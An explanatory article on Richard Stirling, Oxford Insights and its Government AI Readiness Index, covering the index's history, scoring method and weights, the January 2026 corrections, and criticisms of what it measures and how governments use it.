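# Richard Stirling and the Government AI Readiness Index

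## Who is Richard Stirling, and how did he come to rank governments on AI?

Richard Stirling is a former UK government official who co-founded Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments on technology. Before he worked on artificial intelligence (AI), he spent several years on open data, data that anyone may use and share without charge or restrictive licence. Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks national governments by how well prepared they are to use AI in public services. The first edition, published in December 2017, covered only members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Later editions cover nearly every country.

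### Government and open data

Stirling began his career at the centre of the UK government. He worked in the Treasury, the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit and the Implementation Unit, according to *Richard Stirling*, a speaker biography from about 2019 on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The Strategy Unit dealt with long-term policy, while the Implementation Unit checked whether departments were carrying out ministers' decisions. Stirling also worked directly for Francis Maude, the minister who ran the Cabinet Office from 2010 to 2015, on making government cheaper and more efficient.

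The same biography credits him with leading the design and implementation of the UK's open data policy and the creation of the What Works Network. The network is a group of centres that collect evidence on which policies succeed in fields such as policing, education and health, so that officials can consult it before they spend money.

The Cabinet Office was responsible for that policy, and its Transparency Team had led the release of government data since 2009. Paul Maltby, then the Cabinet Office's director for open data, wrote in *Open data* (2014) that the team's website, data.gov.uk, held more than 10,000 datasets by early 2014. Some of the uses were modest and practical. A surfer who kept finding Tregantle beach closed for firing practice asked for the range's timetable, and the team helped the Ministry of Defence publish it.

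Stirling described his role to Canadian members of parliament on 10 April 2014. In the hearing's transcript, the Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2014), he calls himself "instrumental" in the UK's rollout. He said he worked in the Cabinet Office to write the initial policy and then on the first 12 months of releases. This is a little more modest than the biography's "led". Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so both versions probably come from him, and neither is independent evidence of how much of the policy was his.

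He told the committee that orders from the centre did not work well, and neither did setting a standard once and expecting everyone to follow it. Each of 454 local authorities was supposed to publish the same simple table every month in the same format, but they produced "around 400 elegant variations on the theme" because staff were following a process without being able to see what a correct file looked like. His employer's remedy was a tool that let officials upload a file and find out at once whether it met the standard.

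By then Stirling was International Director of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London non-profit. Tim Berners-Lee and Nigel Shadbolt founded it in 2012, according to data.govt.nz's *Richard Stirling hangout*. The UK government provided its first funding. The institute trained people, supported start-ups and brought companies, academics and officials together to work on particular problems. As an example of its results, Stirling told the committee that the institute and others had found £200 million of possible National Health Service savings in prescription data. Maltby explains that the savings would come from family doctors prescribing generic statins instead of identical branded ones.

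Stirling stayed at the institute for about four years. He was still its International Director in early 2016, when he spoke to officials and the public in New Zealand. He designed the institute's corporate membership programme and led its advisory practice. According to ITIF, he advised governments including those of the UK, Malaysia, Singapore, Tanzania and the city of Shanghai.

Stirling already used country rankings in his work. At the Canadian hearing he held up a chart from the Open Data Barometer, a comparison of 77 countries that the ODI supported. He pointed out that Canada ranked eighth for releasing data and suggested it could "move up in the rankings" by revisiting a few core datasets. Another witness, Joanne Bates of the University of Sheffield, thought the Barometer was the best comparative data available but wanted a different kind of research alongside it. She said such rankings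 are quantitative and don't show who gains and who loses from a government's decisions about data. She also warned the committee against assuming that releasing data leads directly to benefits for society.

### Oxford Insights

Stirling started Oxford Insights with Emma Martinho-Truswell, a colleague from the ODI. Creative Innovation Global's *Emma Martinho-Truswell*, a 2019 conference biography, lists her as co-founder and chief operating officer. She had spent three years at the ODI, most recently as Head of Projects and Strategy, and before that had worked on public sector reform in the Australian prime minister's department.

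The company register is the best source for the founding date. Oxford Innovation Consulting Ltd was incorporated on 21 September 2016, according to Endole's *Oxford Innovation Consulting Ltd*, a January 2026 summary of register data. It is almost certainly the legal company behind the Oxford Insights name, because Stirling and an Emma Truswell both appear in its filings, and its registered office, Royal Spa Lodge in Great Malvern, is also the address in the trade association ADS's *Oxford Insights* entry.

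According to those register data, the firm belongs largely to Stirling. Truswell ceased to be a controlling owner in December 2023 and resigned as a director in July 2025, leaving Stirling as the only director and the only person with legal control. Ownership records can't confirm whether he was still chief executive, his title in the 2019 biography, but there is little doubt that he was in charge at the start of 2026. Ministers around the world have heard of the firm, but it is small, with 14 employees in the year to March 2024 and net assets of about £146,000.

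What it sells is advice and practical help, almost all of it to public bodies. On its home page, Oxford Insights' *We make technology work for the public good*, the firm sorts its work into strategy, delivery (building digital services) and evaluation (measuring whether a programme made a difference). The projects on show there in October 2026 were a mixed lot:

- For Bulgaria's Ministry of e-Government, the firm looked for places where "data spaces", arrangements for organisations to share data under common rules, could work.
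- For Ofgem, the energy regulator in Great Britain, it compared how far different UK regulators had adopted AI.
- With the United Nations Development Programme and the government of Kenya, it worked on building AI skills in the Kenyan public sector.

Other projects have no AI in their titles, such as a Ministry of Justice project to connect people with bail accommodation and so ease pressure on prisons. For an example of the sums involved, the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport awarded Oxford Innovation Consulting Ltd a contract worth £74,600 in August 2021, according to Contracts Finder (2021), the government's procurement website. The contract was for a study of about five months on how British AI research becomes commercial products and what part technical standards play in that.

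### What a composite index is

The index is free, and it is a different sort of product from a consulting project. It is a composite index, a single score that combines many separate measurements. Nobody can measure a government's readiness for AI directly, so the compilers measure things that seem to go with readiness and use them as proxies.

Each measurement is an indicator. One possible indicator is whether a country has published a national AI strategy, and another is how much it spends on software. The index averages related indicators into a dimension, such as digital skills. It then combines related dimensions into pillars, and the pillars into a final score that determines the country's rank.

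The 2021 edition grouped 42 indicators into three pillars, which covered government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States ranked first of 160 countries and Singapore second, as Nextgov reported in *U.S. Tops Government AI Readiness Index* (2022). Singapore was ahead on the government pillar, but American technology companies raised the United States' total score.

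Any index that averages scores can hide differences between countries. Suppose one country scores 90 for its technology sector, 60 for its data and 30 for its government, while another scores 60 for all three. With equal weights, both get an overall score of 60. A reader who sees only that score cannot tell a country with strong technology companies and a weak civil service from one that is middling throughout, although their ministers would need very different advice.

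Oxford Insights says it combines so much because readiness has several sides. The firm wrote in *Government AI Readiness 2022* (2023) that it wanted to know how ready a government is to use AI in delivering services to its citizens, and that an answer had to cover both government and technology. It aimed to help governments acquire the skills, rules and infrastructure they would need to make good decisions about AI. A government could therefore score well without yet using much AI.

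Oxford Insights gives the index away partly because it is meant to prompt governments to prepare, and it can only do that if they read it. The firm released the 2023 edition under a Creative Commons licence that lets others copy and adapt the material if they credit the source, according to the openAFRICA data site's entry for Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023). Giving it away also has an obvious commercial benefit. A firm of 14 people could not buy the attention that a country ranking gets from newspapers and ministers, and the officials who look up their own country's position are the people who commission the kind of work the firm sells. Outside funders have sometimes helped with the cost, notably Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which supported the 2019 edition.

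### The first edition, December 2017

In the second edition of the index, *Government AI Readiness Index 2019*, Stirling and Hannah Miller (2019) wrote that the 2017 index set out to establish how well placed national governments were to benefit from AI in their own operations and in public services. They called the 2017 index the first of its kind in the world.

The first edition covered only OECD members, evidently 35 of them. Robbins (2019) reports in *Singapore and UK pull ahead in global AI ranking* that the second edition scored 194 countries and territories, of which 159 were new. The remaining 35 match the OECD's membership at the end of 2017.

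The UK ranked first, followed by the United States, Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands, France, Japan and Australia, according to the list IoT Tech News (2017) published on 12 December. The inputs included digital skills and the number of AI start-ups. Estonia did well on both, which the firm attributed to the country's long effort to move government online. *UK Ranked First in AI Readiness Index*, a blog post by the British company Dashboard, adds data quality and public-sector innovation to the inputs. The post is a weaker source, but it is consistent with the IoT Tech News report.

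Several of these inputs describe a country more than its government. The firm's explanation of the result did too, saying that the UK's position reflected "its world-leading centres for AI research and strong technology industry". Good laboratories and start-ups may well make it easier for a ministry to adopt AI, by giving it people to hire and products to buy, but they are not evidence that it has done so or that its own records and staff are ready.

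The firm's commentary also named China, Russia, the United States and Canada as rivals that might overtake the UK, which had come first. The ranking covered only OECD members, so it did not include China or Russia.

Public references to the ranking soon omitted this qualification. On 25 January 2018, about six weeks after publication, Theresa May, then prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the UK was already "recognised as first in the world" for its preparedness to bring AI into public services (May 2018, *PM's speech at Davos 2018*). She did not name the index, but her wording closely matches the question that Oxford Insights had set itself, and Dashboard's post says that she had responded to the ranking. The BBC's *UK PM seeks 'safe and ethical' artificial intelligence* brought the claim to a wider audience.

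Three months later, a minister did name the index. On 26 April 2018 Margot James, the minister for digital, announced a package of almost £1 billion for AI from government and industry. Her prepared statement, published in *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, correctly described the UK as first "among OECD countries". Liam Byrne, replying for the Labour opposition, called Britain's digital networks lamentable and its skills base alarmingly thin, and complained that France was putting in far more new money. James answered that the country started from a good base and cited the index again, but this time said Oxford Insights had put the UK "at No. 1 across the world".

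Even apart from the missing countries, this was an odd use of the index, because Byrne had asked about research spending, broadband, schools and jobs, while the index was meant to measure how prepared the government was to use AI in its own work. Still, within five months of the index's first appearance, a minister was using a very small consultancy's ranking to answer criticism in the Commons.

There was no edition in 2018, so the common description of the index as annual since 2017 is slightly wrong. Smith (2019), in *UK knocked off top spot in international AI ranking*, noted that the edition published in May 2019 was only the second. The index has come out for every year since then, and the edition dated 2025 is the eighth. The 2019 edition covered the whole world, and the UK narrowly lost first place to Singapore, which could not have appeared in the 2017 table because it is not an OECD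 member.

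## How is a country's score worked out, and how has the method changed?

On 27 October 2026, Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition of the index as the latest on its website. The next edition may come out soon, since the firm published several past editions in December. It first published the 2025 edition in December 2025, then reissued it in January 2026 with corrected scores, which are the valid ones.

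Since 2019, the compilers have worked out each country's score by collecting indicators, converting them to a common scale and averaging them. They have changed nearly everything else, including which indicators they use, how they group them and, in 2025, what the index is meant to measure.

### The 2019 edition

For the 2019 edition, which IDRC commissioned, Miller and Stirling scored 194 countries and territories on 11 indicators, grouped into four clusters: governance, infrastructure and data, skills and education, and government and public services. Some information came from their own desk research, for example into AI strategies. They took the number of AI start-ups from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies. Other inputs were already indexes, such as the United Nations' index of online government, so the final score was partly an average of figures that were themselves averages.

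Singapore came first with 9.186, evidently out of ten, and the UK came second with 9.069. Japan came tenth with 8.582, about 0.6 points behind Singapore.

Miller and Stirling put the most emphasis on the gap between the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. No African or Latin American country made the top 20. Isaac Rutenberg, a technology law specialist in Nairobi who wrote the edition's chapter on Africa, counted only 12 of the continent's 54 countries in the top 100 and none in the top 50. The Asia-Pacific region did as badly on average, but its countries' rankings were much further apart, with Singapore first and North Korea 193rd.

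Miller and Stirling thought that governments in the Global South might miss the economic gains from AI and that uneven adoption could widen global inequality. They also wrote that they did not mean to "create or fuel a global race for AI". The gap they found partly reflects what they counted, since rich countries have more start-ups and keep better statistics. Rutenberg noted that the usual measures of innovation, such as patent applications, don't suit African conditions well.

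China ranked only 20th, even though its central and local governments were already using AI in public services. Miller and Stirling attributed the low rank largely to missing data. Sriganesh Lokanathan, who wrote the Asia-Pacific chapter, expected China to rise the following year.

### Three pillars, 2020 to 2024

The 2020 edition replaced the four clusters with three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The pillars contained 10 dimensions and 33 indicators. This structure lasted for five editions, and by 2024 the index had 40 indicators and covered 188 countries, as the Tashkent Times reported.

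Stirling's part in the method is harder to see after 2019. *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues, 2022) does not list him as an author, and neither do the 2023 and 2025 editions, so the later choices about the method are best treated as the firm's.

In 2020 the firm also published a separate ranking of how responsibly governments use AI. It covered only 34 countries and was based on inclusivity, accountability, transparency and privacy. The United States and the UK, which led the main table, did much worse in it. Keeping the two rankings apart makes sense because a government with excellent data and computers is as well equipped to watch its citizens as to improve its services.

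The 2025 edition has no separate ranking. Its compilers say that the main score takes account of people's rights and freedoms. The drawback is that a country can now make up for a poor record on rights with good data centres.

**Putting indicators on one scale.** A count of start-ups and a survey of internet access come in different units, so the compilers first turn each into a score from 0 to 100. The standard technique, min-max normalisation, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the rest in proportion:

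score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the lowest country has 5 broadband subscriptions per 100 people and the highest has 45, a country with 25 scores 50. This kind of score is relative, so if the highest country rises to 65 and no other country's figure changes, the country with 25 drops to 33.

Some data is missing because many governments publish little about themselves and international surveys often leave out small countries. Suppose a country scores 80 and 70 on two indicators and has no figure for a third. Counting the gap as zero gives an average of 50, while ignoring it gives 75. A common compromise is to fill the gap with the average for countries in the same region and income group. If that average is 45, the result is 65. This is usually fairer than a zero, but it makes an unusual country look like the others in its group.

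The compilers have to leave a country out when too much of its data is missing. This is probably why the 2021 edition ranked 160 countries, while the 2019 edition scored 194. A country can therefore gain places because others above it have dropped out of the table.

In the three-pillar editions, the firm took a plain average at every level, from the indicators up to the final score. This gave some indicators far more influence than others.

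The data and infrastructure pillar of 2024 is a good example. It had three dimensions, so each made up a ninth of the final score. *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California, Los Angeles project site, lists five sources for the infrastructure dimension, including a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, but only two for data representativeness, which concerns who is online and so appears in the data. If each source supplied one indicator, the influence of a single indicator was:

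- in infrastructure, 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45, or 2.2% of the final score
- in data representativeness, 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18, or 5.6%

A rise of 20 points on one indicator would therefore add 0.4 points to a country's total in the first case and 1.1 in the second. The second indicator counts two and a half times as much because it is grouped with fewer others, and nobody had to judge it more important.

The effect is greatest where a dimension has only one indicator. The government pillar had four dimensions, each worth a twelfth of the total score. If one of them depended entirely on whether a country had a national AI strategy, publishing one would raise the country's score by up to 8.3 points out of 100. Publishing a strategy also costs much less than building a supercomputer. According to the Tashkent Times, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia all formalised their plans for AI in 2024.

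### The 2025 edition

Earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed the question to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They assessed 195 countries using 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars.

They gave three reasons. Public services are only one way people benefit from AI, and a government can also buy AI, develop it, or help schools, hospitals and businesses use it. AI also does harm, and a measure confined to public services captures little of how a government deals with that harm. Finally, governments were already using the index for advice on their whole response to AI, and the authors wanted to make it suitable for that.

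The six pillars follow from an account of how a government's actions lead to public benefit:

- **Policy capacity** is the ability to design and carry out AI policy. It takes in a clear national plan, the resources to go with it and cooperation with other countries.
- **Governance** covers the principles and rules that shape how people develop and use AI, and whether the public sector applies them to itself.
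- **AI infrastructure** means computing power, the technical systems around it, and good data that can move securely.
- **Public sector adoption** concerns whether the government tries out AI on its own problems and expands what works. Existing online services count here too.
- **Development and diffusion** measures the strength of the country's AI companies, the supply of skilled people, and how far businesses and researchers use the technology.
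- **Resilience** is about managing the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, and watching for new risks to safety and security.

Iida and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is normative, meaning it sets out what governments ought to think about. They tried to stay neutral about methods, so a country that relies on voluntary codes can score as well as one that passes a law if both reach similar goals.

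The new question moved the index somewhat away from its original subject. Estonia has the world's highest score for public sector adoption, 99.63, but ranks 21st overall. China scores 49.02 on the same pillar, below Uganda and Bhutan, but ranks 8th overall.

### Egypt's score, step by step

Egypt shows how the 2025 total comes together. In the December version it scored 57.5 overall and a perfect 100 for policy capacity, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. If all six pillars counted equally, the other five would have to average 49:

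(6 × 57.5 − 100) ÷ 5 = 49

The pillars do not count equally. Iida and colleagues publish the pillar scores without the weights, but the weights can be worked out from the scores and totals. Policy capacity and resilience count for 10% each, and governance and public sector adoption for 15% each. AI infrastructure counts for 25%, as does development and diffusion. These weights reproduce the published totals of the United States, France, the UK and Canada to within a hundredth of a point.

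The unequal weights also fit the December version. The bank Credit Libanais published all six of Lebanon's scores from that version, with a total of 34.38. The unequal weights give exactly that total, while a plain average gives 33.56.

With Egypt's corrected scores from January, the sum looks like this:

| Pillar | Egypt's score | Weight | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 100.00 | 10% | 10.00 |
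| AI infrastructure | 47.71 | 25% | 11.93 |
| Governance | 67.50 | 15% | 10.13 |
| Public sector adoption | 60.07 | 15% | 9.01 |
| Development and diffusion | 47.68 | 25% | 11.92 |
| Resilience | 61.14 | 10% | 6.11 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **59.10** |

Equal weights would have given Egypt 64.02, almost five points more. Its perfect mark for policy capacity adds only 10 points to its score, less than its mediocre 47.71 for infrastructure adds. Switzerland, by contrast, scores just 39 for policy capacity but has strong infrastructure and a strong AI sector. It ranks 26th, while Egypt ranks 52nd.

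The weights matter more than the number of pillars to an official hoping to raise a country's position. Ten extra points for infrastructure add 2.5 points to the total, while ten for policy capacity add 1, but the infrastructure points will normally cost far more to get.

### China's move from 23rd to 8th

China ranked 23rd in 2024 and 8th in 2025. Iida and colleagues link the rise to growing evidence of Chinese strength, including research output equal to that of the United States, the UK and the European Union combined, capable models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and more than $140 billion of state investment in computer chips.

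Some of China's 15-place rise surely reflects real progress, but its 2024 and 2025 ranks aren't directly comparable. Between the two editions, the firm replaced three equally weighted pillars with six unequally weighted ones, increased the number of indicators from 40 to 69 and added seven countries. Measuring how much China itself had changed would require scoring both years' data by the same method.

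The weights alone affect a country's rank. China is second only to the United States on AI infrastructure and on development and diffusion, the two pillars that together make up half the score. A plain average of the six pillars, using the same January data, would put China 12th, four places lower than its weighted rank.

Other countries also moved a long way that year. Spain rose from 31st to 13th, and Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* reported that Kazakhstan gained 16 places in the December version. Middle East AI News traced Egypt's rise from 111th in 2019 to 65th in 2024 and 51st in 2025, but the method changed completely twice over that period. Comparing countries within one edition is much safer because they are all scored by the same method.

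China's rank of 8th may also be too low. Iida and colleagues believe China would rank higher if more information were available, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. That may explain part of its poor score for public sector adoption. Miller and Stirling had much the same problem in 2019, and the additional indicators have not solved it.

### The January 2026 correction

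On 24 December 2025, Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* that the 2025 edition ranked China 6th, Singapore 7th and South Korea 8th. In January the firm replaced the report. A footnote to the new rankings says that the December publication contained "incorrect scores and rankings" and that the new data had been validated, but it does not explain what had gone wrong.

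| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st, 87.20 | 1st, 88.36 |
| France | 3rd, 77.27 | 2nd, 80.81 |
| United Kingdom | 2nd, 77.64 | 3rd, 77.75 |
| South Korea | 8th | 5th, 76.89* |
| Germany | 5th, 75.50 | 6th, 76.78* |
| China | 6th, about 75.5 | 8th, 76.27* |
| Philippines | 49th, 57.76 | 43rd, 60.51* |
| Egypt | 51st, 57.53 | 52nd, 59.10* |

*Calculated from the January pillar scores and the weights above.

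China lost two places even though its score went up, because South Korea and Singapore gained more and overtook it. Egypt also fell in the ranking despite a higher score. The average score rose in all nine regions, by between half a point and two points.

The errors affected more than one pillar. Lebanon's scores for infrastructure, development and diffusion, and resilience all changed, while its other three stayed the same. For the Philippines, the largest known change was in governance, from 70.84 to 83.34. A rise of exactly 12.5 points looks more like the result of marking one item differently than of using a new data source.

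The firm did not update all of the text to match its corrections. The January report still describes the Philippines as up seven places, which was true when it ranked 49th, but it now ranks 43rd, a rise of 13. The regional chapter gives Australia, in 9th place, a score of 73.11, which is lower than 12th-placed Canada's 74.66. Australia's pillar scores in the new table come to 75.73, which fits its rank, so 73.11 is probably left over from December.

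Oxford Insights had corrected the index before. It reissued the 2023 edition on 20 December 2023, two weeks after it first appeared, with what it called minor corrections. The 2025 changes were larger, and newspapers and ministries had already announced the original results.

Small errors can move countries several places because many scores are close together. In the January version, the six countries from 3rd to 8th are within a point and a half of one another. Greece, the Philippines and Iceland, from 42nd to 44th, are separated by about two hundredths of a point. Correcting such errors could change the order of the countries just below France, but would not overturn the United States' lead of more than seven points.

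## Who uses the ranking, and how far can it be trusted?

Newspapers, ministers and researchers cite the index, and officials in several countries evidently read it. There is much less evidence that it has changed what any government does.

### Governments and international bodies

In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) write that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and the G20, a forum of large economies, use the index as a key benchmark of progress on AI. They do not name a UNESCO or G20 document that uses it this way, so the claim is best read as the firm's own account of its influence. Even if both bodies cite the index in background papers, they may not base decisions on it.

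Official interest is easier to trace at national level. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency keeps the 2022 report by Rogerson and colleagues and the 2023 edition on its website, and South Korea's National Assembly Library has the corrected 2025 report. As early as 2018, UK ministers quoted the first edition to defend their record.

A high rank is also useful publicity. Al Khawaldeh (2025), in *UAE government ranks 13th globally and first in MENA*, reported in an Abu Dhabi newspaper that the United Arab Emirates had climbed six places and led the Middle East and North Africa in the 2024 edition. The headline gave the country's rank as 13th, but the first sentence gave it as 12th. The country is 19th in the corrected 2025 table, behind Saudi Arabia and Israel.

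Saudi Arabia has gone further and made a high ranking a target. Its 2024 data and AI strategy aims to place the country among the world's top 15 for AI, according to Levy Yeyati (2025) in *Are we ready for AI?* The wording he quotes does not tie the target to any one index. Saudi Arabia now ranks 15th in Oxford Insights' index, so it has met the target if that index is the measure.

Publicity and targets show that governments care about their rank, but not that it has changed what they do. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, of Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires and the Inter-American Development Bank, argues that governments "invest for the index", spending on whatever raises their score. He writes that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to get noticed by indexes such as Oxford Insights', even when they had almost no money to carry them out.

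He calls this evidence anecdotal. Many governments were writing AI strategies in those years, and it is hard to know which would have done so without a ranking. But if he is right, the index did change policy, mainly by leading governments to produce new documents.

### Published strategies and working systems

This leads to the most serious criticism of the index, that it may reward governments for publishing plans rather than for getting AI to work. Levy Yeyati makes this criticism in a comparison of the main AI indexes. He started with five, from Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tortoise Media, Stanford University and the OECD, though the OECD's covers digital technology in general.

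He put all the scores on one scale and worked out the correlation between each pair of indexes. A correlation of 1 means the scores in two indexes rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relationship. The average correlation among the five indexes was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when he added two newer ones, the AGILE index of AI governance and the Global Index on Responsible AI.

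The averages conceal large differences between pairs:

| Pair of indexes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 |
| Oxford Insights and AGILE | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

Levy Yeyati's main finding is that the indexes don't agree, but Oxford Insights' index and the IMF's give countries very similar scores. He distinguishes readiness, the capacity to adopt AI, from preparedness, the capacity to cope with the changes it brings, and says the difference matters enormously for policy. The similar scores are awkward for this argument because he treats Oxford Insights' index as a measure of readiness and the IMF's as a measure of preparedness.

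A table in the Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) also groups the Oxford Insights and IMF indexes together. It sorts nine AI indexes by whether they deal with demand for AI, supply of it or both, and lists these two under demand and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool under supply. A country can be good at using AI without inventing much of it, so low correlations between demand and supply indexes don't necessarily mean that either type is flawed.

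Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of countries. The Stanford tool covers 36, while the Oxford Insights edition in the comparison covers 183. A comparison over a short list of countries tends to produce a lower correlation, because two indexes can easily both rank Norway above Niger but put Norway and Finland in a different order. Levy Yeyati accepts that coverage, timing and differences in source data explain part of the result.

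Even so, two indexes can agree because they share the same weaknesses. Both tend to give richer countries higher scores. In Levy Yeyati's figures, a country with twice the income per person tends to score about five points higher on Oxford Insights' index. Latin American and Caribbean countries score about nine points lower than other countries with the same income. He thinks the indexes miss much of what the region does well, though he accepts that it really is behind. The calculation cannot show how much of the gap comes from each.

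The exact figures call for some caution. In a related comparison of regional averages, the paper reports Oxford Insights samples of 58 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean and 306 elsewhere. The world has only about 200 countries, so some must appear more than once.

None of these correlations shows that the index favours strategies over working systems. Levy Yeyati supports that claim with examples of innovation that he says the indexes overlook, including farming services in India, financial technology in Nigeria and mobile money in Kenya. These examples help show what an index can miss, but mobile money is not mainly an AI achievement.

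In the 2025 index, Algeria ranks 89th and Bhutan 101st, although Bhutan scores 73.11 for public sector adoption and Algeria only 26.42. Algeria scores 65.5 for policy capacity, compared with Bhutan's 12. Under the weights that reproduce the published results, that difference is worth 5.35 points, about twice the gap between the two countries' totals of about 42.1 and 39.4. Without the policy capacity pillar, Bhutan would be ahead.

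Policy capacity covers more than publishing a strategy, but a high score for it doesn't guarantee a high score for adoption. The four countries with a perfect 100 for policy capacity (Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the UK) score between 60 and 84 for adoption, while Peru scores 72.5 for policy capacity and 90.4 for adoption.

The firm's new method addresses some of the criticism. Policy capacity makes up only a tenth of the total, and adoption now has its own pillar. Iida and colleagues also acknowledge that many countries with strategies still lack dedicated funding for them. Uruguay, which Levy Yeyati complained got too little credit for its digital public services, scores 83.22 for adoption, well above the UK's 68.93. It ranks only 55th overall, largely because it scores 31.19 for development and diffusion, which carries more weight than adoption.

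Scores on the adoption pillar depend on online services in general as well as AI, so a government with an excellent tax website and very little AI could score well.

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, had raised a related objection in 2023. It criticised the index for giving equal weight to "just 10 indicators", so that having an AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use. The 2022 edition actually had 39 indicators and ten dimensions. But the objection to equal weights was fair, since weighting everything equally is also a judgement about what matters. So are the unequal weights used in 2025, and readers are entitled to ask for the reasons behind them.

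Chatham House also questioned what such indexes leave out, suggesting that a free press, open institutions, the rule of law and economic equality might be better indicators of whether a country can use AI for the common good. It also worried that states which treat AI as a race might skip ethical precautions. Oxford Insights says its 2025 measures take account of rights and freedoms, but it still publishes a league table, which encourages governments to think about whom they can overtake.

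### Missing data in poorer countries

The index covers poorer countries better than most of its rivals, but it often has little information about them. In *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) checked how many of the African Union's 55 member states different readiness assessments covered, counting a state as covered if an assessment had at least one indicator for it. Oxford Insights' 2022 edition covered 52, compared with 16 for Stanford's AI Index.

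Diallo and colleagues then manually examined the sources behind the Oxford Insights scores. One indicator of the quality of engineering and technology education came from the QS World University Rankings. QS ranks about 1,500 universities, and the only African ones are in South Africa and Egypt. Half of its reputation score comes from surveys of academics. The rival Shanghai ranking relies mainly on measurable output, and its top 1,000 for 2023 included universities in five African countries.

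The index took its open data indicator from the Global Data Barometer, which covered 109 countries, 23 of them in Africa. According to Diallo and colleagues, the index gave countries without data a zero, when "not available" would have been more accurate. More than half of Africa's governments therefore got the lowest possible mark for open data without being assessed by the Barometer.

One such zero has a modest effect. If open data was one of five indicators in its dimension, it made up about 2.2% of the final score, so a country that should have scored 40 but received zero would lose 0.9 points. Where scores are close, the country could still drop several places. A country missing from one international survey is also usually missing from others, so it may receive more than one zero.

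A lack of local knowledge can also make a score too high. Mauritius ranked 57th in the 2022 edition, the highest in Africa, and scored well on data and infrastructure. Diallo and colleagues studied its data policies and found weaknesses in regulation that the score did not reflect. They found the reverse in Kenya, where the government was putting considerable effort and money into AI despite a low score on the government pillar.

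The firm's stated rule for choosing sources still allows large regional gaps in the data. Oxford Insights (2024) said in the 2023 edition that it selects indicators with data for the majority of countries. The Global Data Barometer qualifies because it covers 109 countries, more than half of the 193 in that edition, but it leaves out most of Africa.

The 2025 edition has wider coverage, including Somalia and Equatorial Guinea, which were missing in 2022. The only African Union member it leaves out is the Sahrawi Republic, which has limited international recognition. But including a country does not improve the data about it. Eighteen countries, eight of them in Africa, score exactly zero for policy capacity. Some may have no AI policy, while others may have one that the researchers missed, and readers cannot tell which from the table.

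Diallo and colleagues recommend reading each country's laws and strategies in context. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology also takes more account of local conditions, according to Levy Yeyati, but he notes that the more closely an assessment fits one country, the harder it is to compare with others. He proposes an index with a common core and extra sections that each government chooses to suit its priorities. That could give better advice, but governments would have a reason to choose the sections in which they expected to do well.

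### Asking governments for evidence

Missing information affects the rankings of powerful countries too. The compilers think China's 8th place is probably too low, because they can see so little of what its government does with AI.

Oxford Insights is asking governments directly for evidence, reasoning that an index can only measure what its compilers can see. Iida and colleagues ended their report in January 2026 by inviting countries to send evidence for the next edition. Oxford Insights published an article explaining the invitation on 4 August, and its website now has a page for submissions.

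This should correct some simple omissions. A ministry may have a useful system that it has never described in public, or a policy that exists only in Portuguese or Lao. Levy Yeyati says that international datasets miss much of Uruguay's and Brazil's work, partly because of language. An official can fix such a gap quickly by sending the right document.

The scheme also favours governments that have the staff and a reason to respond. A country that has made its rank a national target will find someone to assemble the evidence. Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu, which all score zero for policy capacity, may have no staff available to do so. The scheme will do little to raise China's score unless the Chinese government wants to disclose more.

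Governments will also choose what to send, and they are more likely to report a launch than a cancelled project. The compilers can reduce this bias if they ask for things they can check, such as contracts, audits and usage figures, and publish what they receive so that others can dispute it. They could also search harder for evidence about countries that don't reply.

Relying on governments alone would be worse. The OECD scores its members' use of AI in government through a survey that officials fill in. Germany and the United States have no 2025 scores because they did not take part, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*. Both countries have officials who could have completed the survey. Oxford Insights can score a government that doesn't respond to it, so adding submissions to public data is sensible, provided that it doesn't treat a missing response as a failure.

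### Selling advice to the governments it ranks

Oxford Insights advises some of the governments it scores. In a note in the 2025 edition, the firm's chief executive calls it a privilege to have supported many governments as they worked out how AI could serve their priorities. This advisory work raises the worry that the firm might score a client too generously, or a government that hired someone else too harshly.

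A less obvious problem can arise even if everyone is honest. A government with a disappointing rank has a reason to buy advice, and the firm that produced the ranking is a natural choice to provide it. People who write AI strategies for a living may also sincerely overrate the importance of having one.

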